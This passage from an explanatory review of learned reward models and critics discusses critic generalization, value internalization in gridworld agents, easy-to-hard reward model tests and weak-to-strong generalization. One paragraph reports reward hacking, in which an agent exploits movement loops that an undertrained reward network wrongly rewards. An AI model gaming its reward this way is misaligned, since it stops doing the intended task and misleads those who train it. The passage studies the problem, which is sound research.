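| GPQA, science questions | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's advantage was clearly larger on unfamiliar problems, but it did not grow steadily with the size of the shift. In absolute terms, it was largest on MATH 500, the mild shift. Both critics made smaller errors on AIME than on their training problems, probably because the policy fails most AIME problems, so a low prediction is usually right.

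All four tests used the same policy and changed only the problems. Shan and colleagues infer that reasoning also helps a critic keep up with a changing policy, citing their reinforcement learning results. The policy trained with the generative critic finished with an average of 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for the one trained with the classical critic, and its lead grew during training. But both critics kept learning from the policy's new attempts, so the result supports updating a reasoning critic and is only weak evidence of how a frozen one would do.

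### When the source of the reward disappears

One advantage of copying a reward rather than behaviour is that the learner can keep learning where the original source of the reward is absent. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this as a model of how children keep their caregivers' values, using small agents that move around a five-by-five grid with a few obstacles. An agent loses 0.045 in reward for each step forward and receives 0.4 from a caregiver whenever it reaches a green square.

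The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary agent then receives only the penalty for moving, so it soon stops going to the green square. A second agent, which has trained a network to predict the caregiver's rewards, then uses those predictions as its reward. It keeps reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver stays.

The copied reward also helped in harder grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with a caregiver in grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five obstacles and no caregiver. Agents that kept learning from the copied reward did significantly better than agents that stopped learning. The agents using the copied reward did not differ significantly from agents that still had the real reward, though with ten runs of each kind the test could have missed a small difference. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when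 a second agent reached the green square, which could happen only if the first agent moved a boulder out of the way. The first agent kept helping after the caregiver left.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner attribute the transfer to the network having something simple to learn. It only has to recognize which step earns a reward, whereas a policy has to plan a whole route, and new obstacles can make an old plan useless. The extra obstacles in these grids changed the route to the green square but not the square's value, so the step that earned a reward stayed the same. Judging essays or advice is harder, since what makes an answer good can vary from one request to the next.

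Even in this simple world, the copied rewards failed when the network learned from only a twelfth of the data. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while it reached the green square less often. It had found loops of movement that the network wrongly rewarded, a simple case of reward hacking.

### Answers the teacher can't assess

If answers become too good for the teacher to assess, the developer can't use the teacher to check the student. Researchers therefore study substitute cases where they know the right verdicts but withhold them from training.

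Clymer and colleagues trained reward models on easy or low-quality material and tested them on harder or better material. In the code version, each training pair contained one program with a single bug and another with at least four, and the test pairs were of higher quality. A model trained on easy Raven matrices, a kind of pattern puzzle, scored 75% on much harder ones. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing but would be a poor basis for a reward. Three of the nine shifts in difficulty or quality were among the 15 shifts that Clymer and colleagues selected as especially hard.

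These experiments kept the training labels as accurate as possible. A teacher that is out of its depth would instead label the hard answers itself and get some of them wrong. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI created this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by training strong models on the labels of much weaker ones. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

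(student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and a strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. The strong students usually did better than their weak teachers, which shows that a student doesn't have to copy every error. But they recovered less of the gap in reward modelling, the use that matters here, than on standard language tasks.

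Shan and colleagues' critic also became more accurate than its teacher, by training on real outcomes. The critic predicts whether a small policy will succeed. It first learned from reasoning written by GPT-5, which was itself poor at this task. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.129, and the critic's was 0.137 after it learned to copy GPT-5's reasoning. Reinforcement learning on the policy's actual successes and failures then cut the critic's error to 0.051. GPT-5 could presumably solve the problems but knew too little about the policy, so this isn't a case of answers too good for the teacher to understand. The improvement also depended on checkable answers, which a developer lacks in the hardest cases.

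### Tested and untested conditions

The evidence that copied rewards transfer is strongest when the standard for a good answer stays the same, for example when obstacles are added to a grid or a mathematics judge is given new problems. Reasoning before giving a verdict has helped judges in such cases, provided their training included correct labels. Transfer is much less reliable when a feature that usually accompanied right answers in training, such as an agreeable tone, should count against an answer in the new task.

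These experiments don't separate the effects of new prompts and new answers for generative judges. Lin and colleagues separated them, but only for scoring layers and implicit rewards. Mahan and colleagues tested judges that reason, but RewardBench changed the prompts, domains and answers together. A fuller test would train one student judge on a teacher's verdicts, change the prompts, domains and answers one at a time, and compare the student's verdicts with the teacher's and with reliable human labels. The human labels would show whether a student that disagrees with its teacher on unfamiliar answers has made a new mistake or avoided one of the teacher's.
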